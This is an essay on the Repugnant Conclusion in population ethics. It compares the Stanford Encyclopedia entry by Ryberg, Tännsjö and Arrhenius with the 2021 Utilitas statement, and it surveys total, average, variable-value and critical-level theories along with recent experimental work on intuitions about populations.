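# Gustaf Arrhenius and the Repugnant Conclusion: the Stanford Encyclopedia entry and the 2021 joint statement in Utilitas

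## The Repugnant Conclusion and who wrote the two texts

The Repugnant Conclusion is a claim in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The claim is that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named the claim and gave it its standard form in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He thought it unacceptable, and many philosophers agree. Yet several principles that look harmless on their own imply it, and after four decades of argument philosophers still disagree about which of them to give up.

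Jesper Ryberg, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Gustaf Arrhenius survey the attempts to deal with the Repugnant Conclusion in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), which they have since revised. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a five-page statement in the journal *Utilitas*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) deny that a theory must avoid the conclusion to be adequate.

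### Adding up welfare

In this literature, welfare means how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it. A life worth living has positive welfare, a life worse than nothing for that person has negative welfare, and a life barely worth living has welfare just above zero.

The Repugnant Conclusion follows most directly from total utilitarianism, the view that one population is better than another if its total welfare is greater. Suppose one population has 10 billion people, each with welfare 100, and another has 2,000 billion people, each with welfare 1. The totals are 1,000 billion and 2,000 billion, so total utilitarianism ranks the second population above the first, although each person in it has only a hundredth as much welfare.

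The result does not depend on these particular figures. If *N* people have high welfare *h*, then a population at low welfare *l* has a greater total if it contains more than *N* × *h* / *l* people. With the figures above, the threshold is 1,000 billion. Moving *l* closer to zero raises the threshold, but as long as *l* is positive, some number is large enough. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, compares the case to milk in bottles. A vast heap of bottles might hold the greater mass of milk even if each bottle contained a single drop.

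The formula's result also depends heavily on the gap between the two welfare levels. Arrhenius (2017), in *Précis Population Ethics*, contrasts a crowded future of perhaps ten billion people per generation, most with lives barely worth living, with a future of one billion people per generation who mostly live very well. He suggests that most people would prefer the smaller population, while classical utilitarianism could favour an enormous one. If the welfare levels are 100 and 1, however, ten times as many people would not be enough, because the crowded generation would have a total welfare of 10 billion and the smaller one 100 billion. Total utilitarianism favours the crowded future only if the difference in welfare is less than tenfold or the crowded population is much larger.

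Utilitarians had come near this result long before Parfit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes the 1907 edition of Henry Sidgwick's main work, in which he held that utilitarian principles favour population growth until total happiness peaks, even if average happiness peaks earlier. He did not go on to describe a world of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Giving up total utilitarianism does not remove the difficulty. Parfit describes a weaker belief that he calls the Simple View. It holds that whenever a person's life is worth living, that person's existence is good in itself and makes the world better in one respect. Someone can accept this without believing that morality is a matter of maximising a sum. But if each life barely worth living adds even a little value, enough of them would seem to add more than any given number of excellent lives contains.

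How repugnant the conclusion seems depends partly on what the lives in the larger population, usually labelled Z, are like. If they were very short, such as a single ecstatic hour, Parfit thought the conclusion would be significantly less repugnant, because some of the best things in life would still exist. They could also be long lives in which great goods only just outweigh great evils. Parfit wanted readers to consider drabber lives, with nothing bad and very little good, which he had earlier summarized as "muzak and potatoes". He came to think that description too simple, because humans in such conditions would either find inner resources, perhaps by composing long poems in their heads, or find their lives worse than nothing. So he asked readers to imagine beings psychologically much simpler than humans.

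### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit had a second argument, which does not start from totals at all. It compares three populations.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion people at 100 and 10 billion at 60 | 1,600 billion | 80 |
| B | 20 billion people at 85 | 1,700 billion | 85 |

The 10 billion people in A are exactly as well off in A+. The only difference is that A+ contains another 10 billion people, all with lives well worth living. Parfit called this kind of change "mere addition". It makes no one worse off, and it is hard to see how it could make the outcome worse, so A+ is not worse than A.

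A+ and B both contain 20 billion people. In a move from A+ to B, each person in the better-off half would lose 15 units of welfare, and each person in the worse-off half would gain 25. B therefore has higher total and average welfare, and it has no inequality. Someone who cares about total welfare, average welfare or equality, or any mixture of them, will rank B above A+.

But if B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B seems better than A. B has twice as many people as A, each with a welfare of 85 instead of 100.

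The same reasoning then applies to B. Adding 20 billion people at 51, again 60 per cent of the level the others enjoy, lowers the average to 68. Putting everyone at 72.25 instead gives C, which is better than B for the same reasons that B is better than A. Each round doubles the population and cuts welfare by 15 per cent. After 29 rounds, welfare is below 1 and the population is more than five billion billion. The Repugnant Conclusion is that this last population is better than A, and it follows if every step is sound.

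The argument can get from its single steps to the final verdict only if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if C is better than B, and B is better than A, then C must be better than A. "Taller than" is transitive, and most philosophers think "better than" is too. An example of a relation that isn't transitive is "friend of", since a friend's friend may be a stranger. Without transitivity, each comparison could be correct without implying anything about how the last population compares with the first.

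The argument also assumes that all populations are fully comparable, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia entry states explicitly. The first step establishes only that A+ is *not worse* than A. If, for any two populations, either one is better or they are exactly equal, then "not worse" means "at least as good", and B must be better than A, since B is better than A+. Parfit came to doubt that values are always so precise. Suppose that life as a fairly successful writer would be no worse for someone than life as a doctor. Life as a slightly more successful writer would be better than life as a fairly successful one, but it need not be better than life as a doctor, because the two careers may be too different for a slight improvement in one to make it better than the other. If A and A+ are related in this way, B can be better than A+ without being better than A.

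The argument also works without mere addition, which a reader might distrust, for instance because A+ contains an inequality that A lacks. Suppose that the arrival of the extra people raises the first 10 billion from 100 to 101, while the newcomers live at 60. This first step is harder to reject than mere addition, because it makes all the existing people better off and gives the newcomers lives worth living. Levelling everyone to 85 then takes 16 units from each of the better-off and gives 25 to each of the worse-off, and the sequence continues downward as before.

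Parfit later set out a still simpler version, the Continuum Argument, which drops the intermediate populations. Its main premise is that a sufficient gain in the number of people living can always outweigh a slight loss in everyone's quality of life. Repeating such trades leads from A to Z. This premise is stronger than the steps of the Mere Addition Paradox because it trades quality against numbers directly, and someone who already rejects the Repugnant Conclusion may well reject it too. The original paradox is more troubling because it reaches the same conclusion from premises about equality and harmless additions that many opponents of total utilitarianism accept.

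### The search for Theory X

Parfit came to these questions from another puzzle, the Non-Identity Problem. A pregnant woman has an illness that will leave her child permanently disabled unless she takes a simple treatment. Clearly she should take it, because her child will then have a better life. A second woman is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disability; if she waits a few months until she has recovered, she will have a child without it. Most people think she should wait. But the child she would have later is a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Waiting does not give a better life to the child she would have had now, because that child would never exist.

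Parfit held that the two women have equally strong reasons to act, a position he called the No-Difference View. The straightforward way to account for this view is to set aside whom an outcome is better for and say that, other things being equal, the best outcome contains the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living. That principle accounts for both women's reasons, but it also implies the Repugnant Conclusion, as the arithmetic above shows.

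Parfit wanted a theory that could explain the second woman's case without this result. He called it Theory X, and Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, lists four requirements for it: solve the Non-Identity Problem, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, solve the Mere Addition Paradox, and avoid what Parfit called the Absurd Conclusion. In one version of the Absurd Conclusion, a good population becomes bad merely because it grows, even though the proportion of happy to miserable people stays the same. Parfit admitted in 1984 that he had not found such a theory, and philosophers still dispute whether anyone can. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, argue that Parfit's own writings contain all the necessary components, while others have offered proofs that no satisfactory theory exists.

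The Repugnant Conclusion is a problem for more than utilitarians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most people accept some duty to make the world better, at least when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or making a great sacrifice. If other things are equal, so that no promise, right or claim of justice favours either A or Z, only welfare remains to decide between them. Anyone who thinks welfare counts in such a case has to say how it counts when the populations differ in size. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, make the same point about all moral theories on which welfare matters when other things are equal.

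This reply is persuasive, but it shows only that non-utilitarians have a question to answer, and they can still reject total utilitarianism's answer. The reply also does not imply that anyone ought to bring Z about, since a person can consistently think one outcome better than another and still deny any duty to produce it.

### The authors of the two texts

Gustaf Arrhenius is professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University and director of the Institute for Futures Studies, an independent research foundation in Stockholm. In his Institute profile, *Gustaf Arrhenius*, he says he is best known for his research on obligations to future generations and on democratic theory. Within population ethics, he is known mainly for impossibility theorems, which are proofs that no theory can meet every condition on some list of apparently reasonable ones. He published one in *An impossibility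 theorem for welfarist axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000).

His two co-authors on the encyclopedia entry, Tännsjö and Ryberg, had worked on the subject for years. They edited a 2004 collection of essays, also titled *The Repugnant Conclusion*, which includes Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004). The 2006 version of the entry lists Ryberg first, then Tännsjö and Arrhenius. The revised version, Arrhenius, Ryberg and Tännsjö's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2017), lists Arrhenius first.

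The *Utilitas* statement appeared online on 13 April 2021 and is on pages 379 to 383 of volume 33. It has 29 authors, listed in reverse alphabetical order from Stéphane Zuber to Geir Asheim, so readers can't infer that Zuber led the work from his being listed first. The corresponding author is Dean Spears of the University of Texas at Austin. Most of the authors work at universities, including six at Oxford, but two gave their affiliation as the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and one as the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

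Tännsjö, who wrote the entry with Arrhenius and Ryberg, is the only one of the three who signed the statement. Signing was consistent with his own view and with the entry. He had argued since at least 2002 that philosophers ought to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and the entry treats acceptance as one of the available responses.

Arrhenius nonetheless has connections to the statement and its signatories. Zuber and colleagues cite three of his works: the theorem of 2000, a then-forthcoming book, and a 2020 chapter on climate policy written with two signatories, Spears and Mark Budolfson. Four signatories (Spears, Orri Stefánsson, Johan Gustafsson and Tim Campbell) listed the Institute for Futures Studies among their affiliations. Arrhenius was its director at the time. The institute announced in *Gustaf Arrhenius receives prolonged appointment as director of the institute* (2018) that its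 board had extended his term to 2026. Campbell was also one of his co-editors on a handbook, according to the institute's interview about the book, *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*.

None of this shows whether Arrhenius endorsed or opposed the statement. Authors cite work they disagree with, and researchers at an institute do not sign on behalf of its director. His theorems do not show his position either. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whose 1989 proof Zuber and colleagues cite alongside those of Arrhenius, was among the 29 who signed the statement.

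## What the Stanford Encyclopedia entry argues

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of 16 February 2006, Ryberg, Tännsjö and Arrhenius argue that the Repugnant Conclusion looks unacceptable, yet every known way of avoiding it has a serious drawback. The Spring 2009 edition kept the same main text. They sort the responses into eight groups. Six are attempts to avoid the conclusion or to make it trivial. The other two are to accept that no satisfactory theory exists, and to accept the conclusion.

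### New ways of adding up welfare

The simplest alternative to total utilitarianism is average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare. The two views give the same ranking when populations are the same size. But average utilitarianism ranks 10 billion people at welfare 100 above any number of people at welfare 1, so it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also rejects the first step of the Mere Addition Paradox, because adding people at welfare 60 to a population at welfare 100 lowers the average.

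But if only average welfare matters, it makes no difference how many people suffer. Suppose one person lives a life of constant torture, with welfare −100. Average utilitarianism ranks this outcome below one in which a million people are tortured almost as badly, each with welfare −99. This case, from Parfit, is the main reason few philosophers hold the view. The view does little better with good lives, since it ranks a single person at 101 above 10 billion people at 100.

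Variable value theories are a compromise between the total and average views. An extra good life adds a lot of value when few people exist and less when many do, so on these theories Noah had a much stronger obligation to have children after the Flood than anyone has today. If the value added by each extra life shrinks fast enough, the sum never passes a fixed limit. The entry's example is the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

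This blocks the Repugnant Conclusion if the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by the sum of the first *n* terms of the series, where *n* is the number of people. At welfare 1, one person has a value of 1, two people have 1.5, three have 1.75, and no number of people can exceed 2. A single person at welfare 100 has a value of 100, so Z stays below A however many people it contains. A realistic theory would make the additions shrink far more slowly, but the limit would work in the same way. Yew-Kwang Ng's 1989 theory likewise multiplies average welfare by a quantity that grows more and more slowly with population size.

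It is hard to believe that a tormented life matters less because many others are tormented too, even if another happy life perhaps matters less when billions of people are already happy. But if there is a limit to how much value good lives can add in total and no limit to how much bad lives can subtract, population growth alone can turn a good population into a bad one. Suppose happy lives add at most 200 in total and each miserable life subtracts 50. A million happy people and one miserable person might then have a total value of almost 150. Five million happy people and five miserable ones would have at most −50, although the proportions are identical. This is a version of Parfit's Absurd Conclusion.

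Critical-level theories still add up the value of lives, but a life adds value only if its welfare is above some positive level. In the simplest version, each life contributes its welfare minus that level. If the level is 10, each of the 10 billion people in A contributes 90, for a total of 900 billion. Each of the 2,000 billion people in Z contributes −9, for a total of −18,000 billion. Z is therefore far worse than A, and adding more such lives would make it worse.

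Choosing the level is difficult. If it is low, something close to the Repugnant Conclusion returns. With the level at 10, for example, people at welfare 11 contribute 1 each, so a population of slightly more than 900 billion of them ranks above A. If the level is high, the theory implies that adding people with clearly good lives can make an outcome worse.

Many critics object to the idea that adding a life worth living could make the world worse, and a simple example supports their objection. If the critical level is 10, adding 100 people at welfare 1 counts as −900, while adding one person at welfare −50 counts as −60. It would therefore be better to add one person whose life is worse than nothing than 100 people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. In its general form, it says that for any number of lives with any negative welfare, there are situations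 in which adding them would be better than adding some number of lives with positive welfare. For instance, adding a million lives at −50 counts as −60 million, but adding seven million lives at 1 counts as −63 million.

Parfit thought the name unfair, because people who accept such a theory would still regret the existence of anyone who suffers, but he still rejected the theory. The arithmetic does not apply to a variant proposed by Gregory Kavka, in which lives between zero and the critical level have zero value. The 100 people at welfare 1 then add 0, and the person at −50 presumably still makes things worse.

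Ng's theory, like average utilitarianism, also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. The table starts with 100 people at welfare 100 and gives the value of the population after each of the two additions. The variable value row uses the series with the limit of 2.

| Theory | At the start | With 100 more people at 1 | With one more person at −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 10,000 | 10,100 | 9,950 |
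| Average utilitarianism | 100 | 50.5 | 98.5 |
| Variable value | 200 | 101 | 197 |
| Critical level of 10 | 9,000 | 8,100 | 8,940 |

Of these four, only total utilitarianism favours the 100 lives worth living over the one that is worse than nothing, and it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Superior goods, missing people and empty lives

All four theories put welfare on a single scale on which enough small amounts exceed any large one, a feature of the real numbers known as the Archimedean property. Several philosophers, including Parfit, have denied that welfare has this property. They think some goods are superior to others, meaning that a certain amount of the better good is worth more than any amount of the lesser one. In Parfit's illustration, the world loses Mozart's music in the step from A to B, Haydn's in the next step, and Venice in the one after that. By Z only muzak and potatoes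 remain. If no quantity of muzak and potatoes makes up for the loss of the best things in life, then Z contains less welfare than A, however large Z's population is.

Ryberg has argued that this view is still compatible with some versions of the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius raised a more general difficulty. He considered a sequence of kinds of day, from the best to the dullest, in which each kind is only marginally worse than the one before, perhaps by a single pinprick in the left thumb. If some number of the best days is better than any number of the dullest, then somewhere in the sequence some number of one kind is better than any number of the next. Otherwise one could match any number of the best days with enough of the second-best, match those with enough of the third-best, and so on down to the dullest, which contradicts the starting assumption.

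So a believer in superior goods seems to have to say that a pinprick can make a difference that no number of days could compensate for. But the matching argument assumes transitivity and that any two collections of days are comparable. Parfit came to doubt full comparability. A believer in superior goods could reject that assumption too, but would then have to accept a further controversial claim.

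Other philosophers think the discussion is too impersonal. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. If existence and non-existence are also incomparable in value for a person, then people who exist in only one of two outcomes drop out of the comparison, a position called comparativism. When everyone in A would also exist in Z, comparativism implies that A is better, as Parfit wanted, because those people are worse off in Z. But when A and Z are possible future populations with no members in common, nobody's welfare can be compared across the two. Comparativism then implies that they are equally good or incomparable, which hardly solves the problem.

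Comparativism also allows a tiny gain for one person to outweigh enormous losses. Suppose that in one outcome Anna has welfare 50 and a million other people have welfare 100. In the alternative Anna has 51 and a million *different* people have 1. Comparativism implies that the alternative is better, since Anna is the only person who exists in both.

Three related views divide people differently. Presentists separate people who exist now from those who don't, necessitarians separate people who will exist whatever we do from those whose existence depends on our choices, and actualists separate people who exist at some time in the actual world from those who never will. Arrhenius and his two coauthors think these views have problems analogous to those of comparativism. Looser readings of the person-affecting idea avoid some of the problems but again imply the Repugnant Conclusion.

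Christoph Fehige's more radical response is that frustrated preferences make a life worse but satisfied preferences add nothing, so the best possible life has a welfare of zero. The Repugnant Conclusion is then only vacuously true, because no life can have high positive welfare. Fehige also avoids the substance of the conclusion, because he can still rank a population with no frustrated preferences above any population with at least one.

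Fehige's theory has implications that are very hard to accept. Almost any life ordinarily called excellent contains at least one frustrated preference, so on this theory it would have been better if that life had never existed. One year of complete satisfaction would be exactly as good for a person as a hundred such years, and better than a hundred years in which a single preference went unmet.

### Transitivity and desert

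Larry Temkin, Stuart Rachels and Ingmar Persson have explored giving up the transitivity of "better than", which would block the step-by-step argument from A to Z. B could then be better than A+, and A+ better than A, even though A is better than B.

One objection is that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", so denying it is confused. Another, which economists call the money pump, comes from rational choice theory. Someone with the preferences just described would pay a little to exchange B for A, a little more to exchange A for A+, and a little more again to exchange A+ for B. They would then have B again, but less money.

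According to the entry, the main problem with a non-transitive ranking is what it implies for action. On the standard form of consequentialism, an act is right if and only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. If A, A+ and B each have a better alternative, no choice among them is right. This result requires A+ to be *better* than A, whereas the usual version of the paradox claims only that it is not worse. The version in which the added people benefit the existing population supplies the stronger premise. Arrhenius has also reconstructed the argument in terms of what people ought to choose, without appealing to transitivity, and there too every available action is forbidden. If that reconstruction is sound, rejecting transitivity does little to solve the problem.

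Fred Feldman appeals to desert as well as welfare. On his view, which he calls justicism, the value of a pleasure depends partly on whether the person deserves it, and everyone deserves 100 units of pleasure simply for being a person. Someone who receives the full 100 has a life with an intrinsic value of 200. Someone who deserves 100 and receives 1 has a life with a value of −49. Every additional member of Z therefore makes Z worse, and A is much better than Z. The authors find the underlying idea compelling and suggest that it could also support a critical level.

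Their objection, from a 2003 paper by Arrhenius, concerns the phrase "other things being equal". Feldman treats other things as equal if the people in A and Z *deserve* the same. Arrhenius thinks they are equal only if A and Z are equally good in terms of desert. That is not the case if everyone in A gets what they deserve and everyone in Z gets a hundredth of it. If A and Z are equally good in terms of desert, justicism ranks Z above A because Z has more welfare.

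Feldman could answer that no such case is possible for human beings, because they all deserve 100. That answer would be weaker against the version of Z that Parfit came to prefer, whose members are psychologically much simpler than humans and might deserve less.

### Accepting impossibility, or accepting the conclusion

The repeated failures to find the theory Parfit wanted suggest that it may not exist. Arrhenius and others have offered proofs that no theory can meet certain sets of plausible conditions. The Stanford entry draws only a cautious conclusion, repeating Arrhenius's suggestion that such a proof would leave three options, none of them easy: abandon a condition, become a moral sceptic, or explain away the significance of the proof. In his own short encyclopedia article, *Repugnant Conclusion*, Arrhenius (2013) is firmer about the mathematics, stating that the impossibility "has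 been proven", but milder about the consequences, limiting the sceptical option to "this area of ethics".

The last response is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Some defenders grant that it is counterintuitive but argue that the alternatives are worse, since rejecting it means rejecting premises like those of the Mere Addition Paradox. Others think the intuition is mistaken and that the conclusion will stop seeming repugnant to anyone who fully understands it. Either view would remove the most famous problem in population ethics, but the entry adds that this might not be much comfort, because Arrhenius has other impossibility results whose conditions do not include avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion.

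### Is the survey even-handed?

Two of the entry's three authors had already taken positions on the Repugnant Conclusion. Tännsjö had defended accepting it in several works, the earliest of which the entry dates to 1992. In *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?* (1996), Ryberg observed that nobody had yet found a convincing Theory X. The entry lists that paper among those that trace the repugnance to a faulty intuition.

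Arrhenius and his co-authors treat accepting the conclusion more sympathetically than the six ways of avoiding it. They raise objections, often severe ones, to each of the six. Their discussion of acceptance consists mostly of reasons in its favour, with no reply from anyone who finds those reasons unconvincing, and its only warning is the closing remark about further impossibility results. Arrhenius's 2013 article covers the same six ways but does not list acceptance as a separate response, including it only by implication as one way of giving up a condition of a theorem. This may reflect a difference of outlook between him and his co-authors, although a four-page article had to leave something out. The entry's language, however, favours the opponents of acceptance. It calls the result of the Mere Addition Paradox "absurd" and describes it as something that theories must try to avoid.

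Arrhenius's influence on the survey is at least as great as that of his co-authors. The entry cites his work for an objection to all six ways of avoiding the conclusion, for the proofs of impossibility, and for the warning about acceptance. There is good evidence that the entry's general pessimism is not his alone. In *Population axiology*, a separate survey of the field, Greaves also finds that every existing theory, including total utilitarianism, faces objections that at least appear serious. She thinks the impossibility theorems explain why. Greaves later signed the 2021 statement, so this verdict is not limited to people who think a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

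More importantly, the eight responses in the 2006 text leave out the denial of full comparability among populations, although Parfit's last attempt to escape the conclusion depended on it.

### Versions and reception

The order of the authors changed well before the 2017 revision. Arrhenius put his own name first when he cited the Fall 2010 edition in his 2013 article, and the Winter 2014 contents list of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the same order. A more recent contents list still names the same three people, with Arrhenius first. The new order is alphabetical, so it does not show that Arrhenius had taken over the writing.

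Introductions to the topic refer readers to the entry for more detail. 1000-Word Philosophy (2014), a website of short teaching texts, cites it in an essay on the Repugnant Conclusion. In *The Nonsense-On-Stilts Conclusion, Part I*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, a critic attacks a popular article by Tännsjö but recommends the entry as a more thorough treatment and mentions that Tännsjö co-wrote it. The critic mistakenly describes the Repugnant Conclusion as a duty to have as many children as possible, when it only ranks populations.

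Works on other subjects also cite the entry. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists some on wrongful disability, genetic enhancement, the history of genetics, and decisions with infinitely many consequences. One of them is a 2014 decision theory paper by Marcus Pivato, who later signed the 2021 statement.

The entry's best-known phrase describes the Repugnant Conclusion as "one of the cardinal challenges of modern ethics". Similar wording appeared earlier in the description of Ryberg and Tännsjö's 2004 collection, which presents the conclusion as the cardinal problem of modern population ethics. Arrhenius used the entry's phrase again in 2013, and Arrhenius and Andersson repeated it in their 2022 overview. Ryberg's 2019 article for the Routledge encyclopedia, *Repugnant Conclusion*, refers to a "cardinal philosophical task". Much of the phrase's circulation comes from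 the entry's own authors, so it is weak evidence of what the wider field thinks.

When Dean Spears announced the 2021 statement, he quoted the phrase from the Stanford Encyclopedia to show how prominent the problem had become, then reported that 29 scholars thought avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research. Zuber and colleagues do not cite the entry in the statement itself. They credit the Repugnant Conclusion with inspiring the pioneering stage of population ethics but think it now receives too much attention.

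## What the 2021 statement claims and the arguments behind it

The 29 signatories of the 2021 statement agree on three claims. The first and most important is that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough on its own to make a theory inadequate. Zuber and colleagues also write, equivalently, that a theory need not avoid the conclusion to be minimally adequate. The second claim is that the number of plausible principles that imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent, although there may be other reasons for moral scepticism. The third is that other properties of theories are important and may prove decisive.

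### What the signatories leave open

If every acceptable theory had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, total utilitarianism would be ruled out even if all its rivals turned out to be worse. If avoiding the conclusion is only one consideration among several, implying it may count against total utilitarianism, but other considerations could outweigh that.

The signatories deny only that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is necessary. They take no position on whether avoiding it is desirable, and they neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion itself, total utilitarianism or any other theory. Philosophers who find the conclusion deeply repugnant and philosophers who think it is true could therefore both sign. The signatories also stay neutral on population policy, the effects of population growth, and whether "a life worth living" has a clear meaning.

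This neutrality makes it harder to see what the signatories mean by "inadequate". If the Repugnant Conclusion is false, so is every theory that implies it. Since they leave open whether the conclusion is false, "inadequate" can't simply mean "false". The most natural reading is that nobody is yet entitled to dismiss a theory just because it implies the conclusion. The claim is then partly about evidence, and a philosopher who is certain that the conclusion is false has no reason to accept the claim. Several of the signatories' arguments are meant to weaken that certainty.

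The claim about other properties is weaker than it sounds. Even someone who insists on avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion needs other grounds for choosing between average utilitarianism and critical-level theories, since both avoid it. The claim is controversial only if those other properties could justify choosing a theory that implies the conclusion.

The signatories disagree about why their claims are true. Zuber and colleagues summarise five arguments. Each signatory endorses at least one, and some reject one or more of the others.

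### Is the intuition reliable?

The case against the Repugnant Conclusion depends heavily on the intuition that Z is worse than A. One argument is that this intuition is untrustworthy. Much of this argument comes from Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), which goes further than the statement and defends the Repugnant Conclusion as true.

Huemer describes four ways in which the intuition could go wrong. People may imagine living in each world and ask which they would prefer, which ignores how many other people get to live. They may also fail to grasp large numbers. A billion years of some pleasure hardly seems more attractive than a million years of it, although it is a thousand times as much. People are also bad at compounding small quantities. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less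 than a hundred feet. Finally, it is hard to tell a life that is slightly good from one that is slightly bad, so readers who try to picture Z may picture a world of people whose lives are worse than nothing.

Parfit had a reply to the point about large numbers. He granted that people underestimate some large quantities, such as what natural selection can achieve in millions of years. But opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion believe that *no* number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good lives, and they can understand that belief without imagining any particular number. This is a good answer to the charge that they don't understand what they are rejecting, but it doesn't show that their belief is reliable. Someone who underestimates how small values add up might also be confident that they never add up to enough.

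A better test uses small numbers. Ten people at welfare 100 have a total of 1,000, and 1,001 people at welfare 1 have a total of 1,001. Anyone who still prefers the ten can hardly blame an inability to picture a thousand people. Johan Gustafsson, one of the signatories, argues that extreme trade-offs cause the trouble, not large numbers as such, in a chapter the statement cites, *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion* (2022). His diagnosis could apply to small populations as well.

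Psychologists have begun to test what people outside philosophy think. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) report nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one of them, 461 Americans compared a civilisation of 1,000 people with larger ones whose members were less happy, or less unhappy, on a scale from −100 to +100. The researchers told some participants to answer quickly and others to think hard, and told everyone to assume neither civilisation had problems with resources or overpopulation. The table gives the average answers for happy civilisations, where 1 means the civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 is definitely better, 4 means the two are equally good, and 7 means the larger civilisation is definitely better.

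| Larger civilisation | Its total welfare | Quick answers | Reflective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 9 million | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 7 million | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 5 million | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 50 million | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 50 billion | 2.91 | 3.55 |

The small civilisation's total happiness is only 100,000, yet on average participants preferred it to a billion people at +50. Increasing the larger population from 100,000 to a billion barely changed their answers. People would answer this way if they could not grasp large numbers, but also if they believed that no number of moderately happy lives makes up for the loss in quality. The results for unhappy civilisations count somewhat against the first explanation, because participants did respond to the same increase there. Their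 quick answers moved from 3.12 to 3.80 and their reflective answers from 3.19 to 4.22, towards the outcome with less total suffering.

Other results support the sceptics about intuition. Reflection moved answers towards the larger total, although the reflective group still leaned towards the 1,000 people over the billion. The researchers excluded 159 of the 622 people they recruited for misunderstanding what level 0 meant. Of those, 96 thought that someone at level 0 would be extremely unhappy, which is close to the mistake Huemer warns about. In another experiment, 482 participants on average thought it *better* to add 1,000 suffering people to a world of 1,000 people at −100, as long as the newcomers suffered less, a judgement that hardly any philosopher accepts.

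None of the experiments used a population with lives barely worth living. Caviola and colleagues think people would probably prefer a small population at +100 to an enormous one at +1, but did not test this. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Reinstein sums up two commissioned evaluations by calling the research a strong start that needs follow-up.

If the intuition is unreliable, philosophers lose their main evidence against the Repugnant Conclusion. This would not be evidence that the conclusion is true, but the signatories' main claim does not require such evidence.

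### Can the proofs count in the conclusion's favour?

A proof that certain principles imply the Repugnant Conclusion shows that nobody can consistently accept the principles and reject the conclusion, but it doesn't show whether to reject the principles or accept the conclusion. Opponents of the conclusion treat such a proof as a paradox, while some signatories, including Tännsjö, treat it as an argument for the conclusion. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the repugnant conclusion* (2020), Tännsjö writes, "I happen to believe the repugnant conclusion is true", and complains about the loaded names philosophers have given to positions in this field.

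Huemer takes the version of the Mere Addition Paradox in which adding people benefits everyone already there, and shortens it to two steps. The first step raises a million people from welfare 100 to 101 and adds 99 million people at 1. The second puts all 100 million people at 3, which raises total welfare from 200 million to 300 million. If both steps are improvements, a population of 100 million people at 3 is better than one of a million at 100.

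The levelling is more open to doubt than the addition. Each of the original million loses 98 units so that each of the others can gain 2. Someone who thinks tiny gains for many people can't justify an enormous loss for a few will reject this step, even though the population stays the same size.

Refusing it has unwelcome implications, however. Huemer compares this refusal to the view that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. Anyone who holds that view should presumably also think a death worse than any amount of inconvenience, and so want drastically lower speed limits, which would save lives but make journeys longer. Few people want that. If this reasoning is sound, the Repugnant Conclusion is an unusually vivid case of a trade-off that people already accept elsewhere.

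The statement adds to this argument with cases in which new people join a group whose welfare nobody can change. Suppose there are 1,000 people at welfare −10. Adding 10 people at 100 raises the average to about −8.9, while adding 10,000 people at 1 raises it to 0. Average utilitarianism therefore favours adding the 10,000 lives barely worth living, although it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in its usual form.

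Total utilitarianism gives the same ranking here, but it doesn't always. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) describe a case that starts with 10 people at welfare level −10. The options are to add 10 people at 9, or 10,000 people at one millionth of a unit. The first addition brings the average to −0.5 and the second to about −0.01, so average utilitarianism favours adding the 10,000. Total utilitarianism favours adding the 10 people at 9, because they add 90 units of welfare and the 10,000 add a hundredth of a unit.

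Spears and Budolfson prove that a wide range of theories, including total, average and variable value theories, have implications of this kind. Their central assumption is that a group of fixed size matters less and less to the ranking as more people at some other welfare level join the population. Critical-level theories and some theories that give priority to the worst off fall outside the main proof. To include them, Spears and Budolfson broaden the definition again to also cover tiny benefits to people who exist anyway.

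Every real choice leaves some people unaffected, at least those who have already died. Spears and Budolfson therefore see no reason to treat the standard case, which has no unaffected group, as special. If the Repugnant Conclusion disqualifies a theory, they argue, so should its counterpart with an unaffected group. But that would disqualify every plausible theory, so neither conclusion can disqualify a theory.

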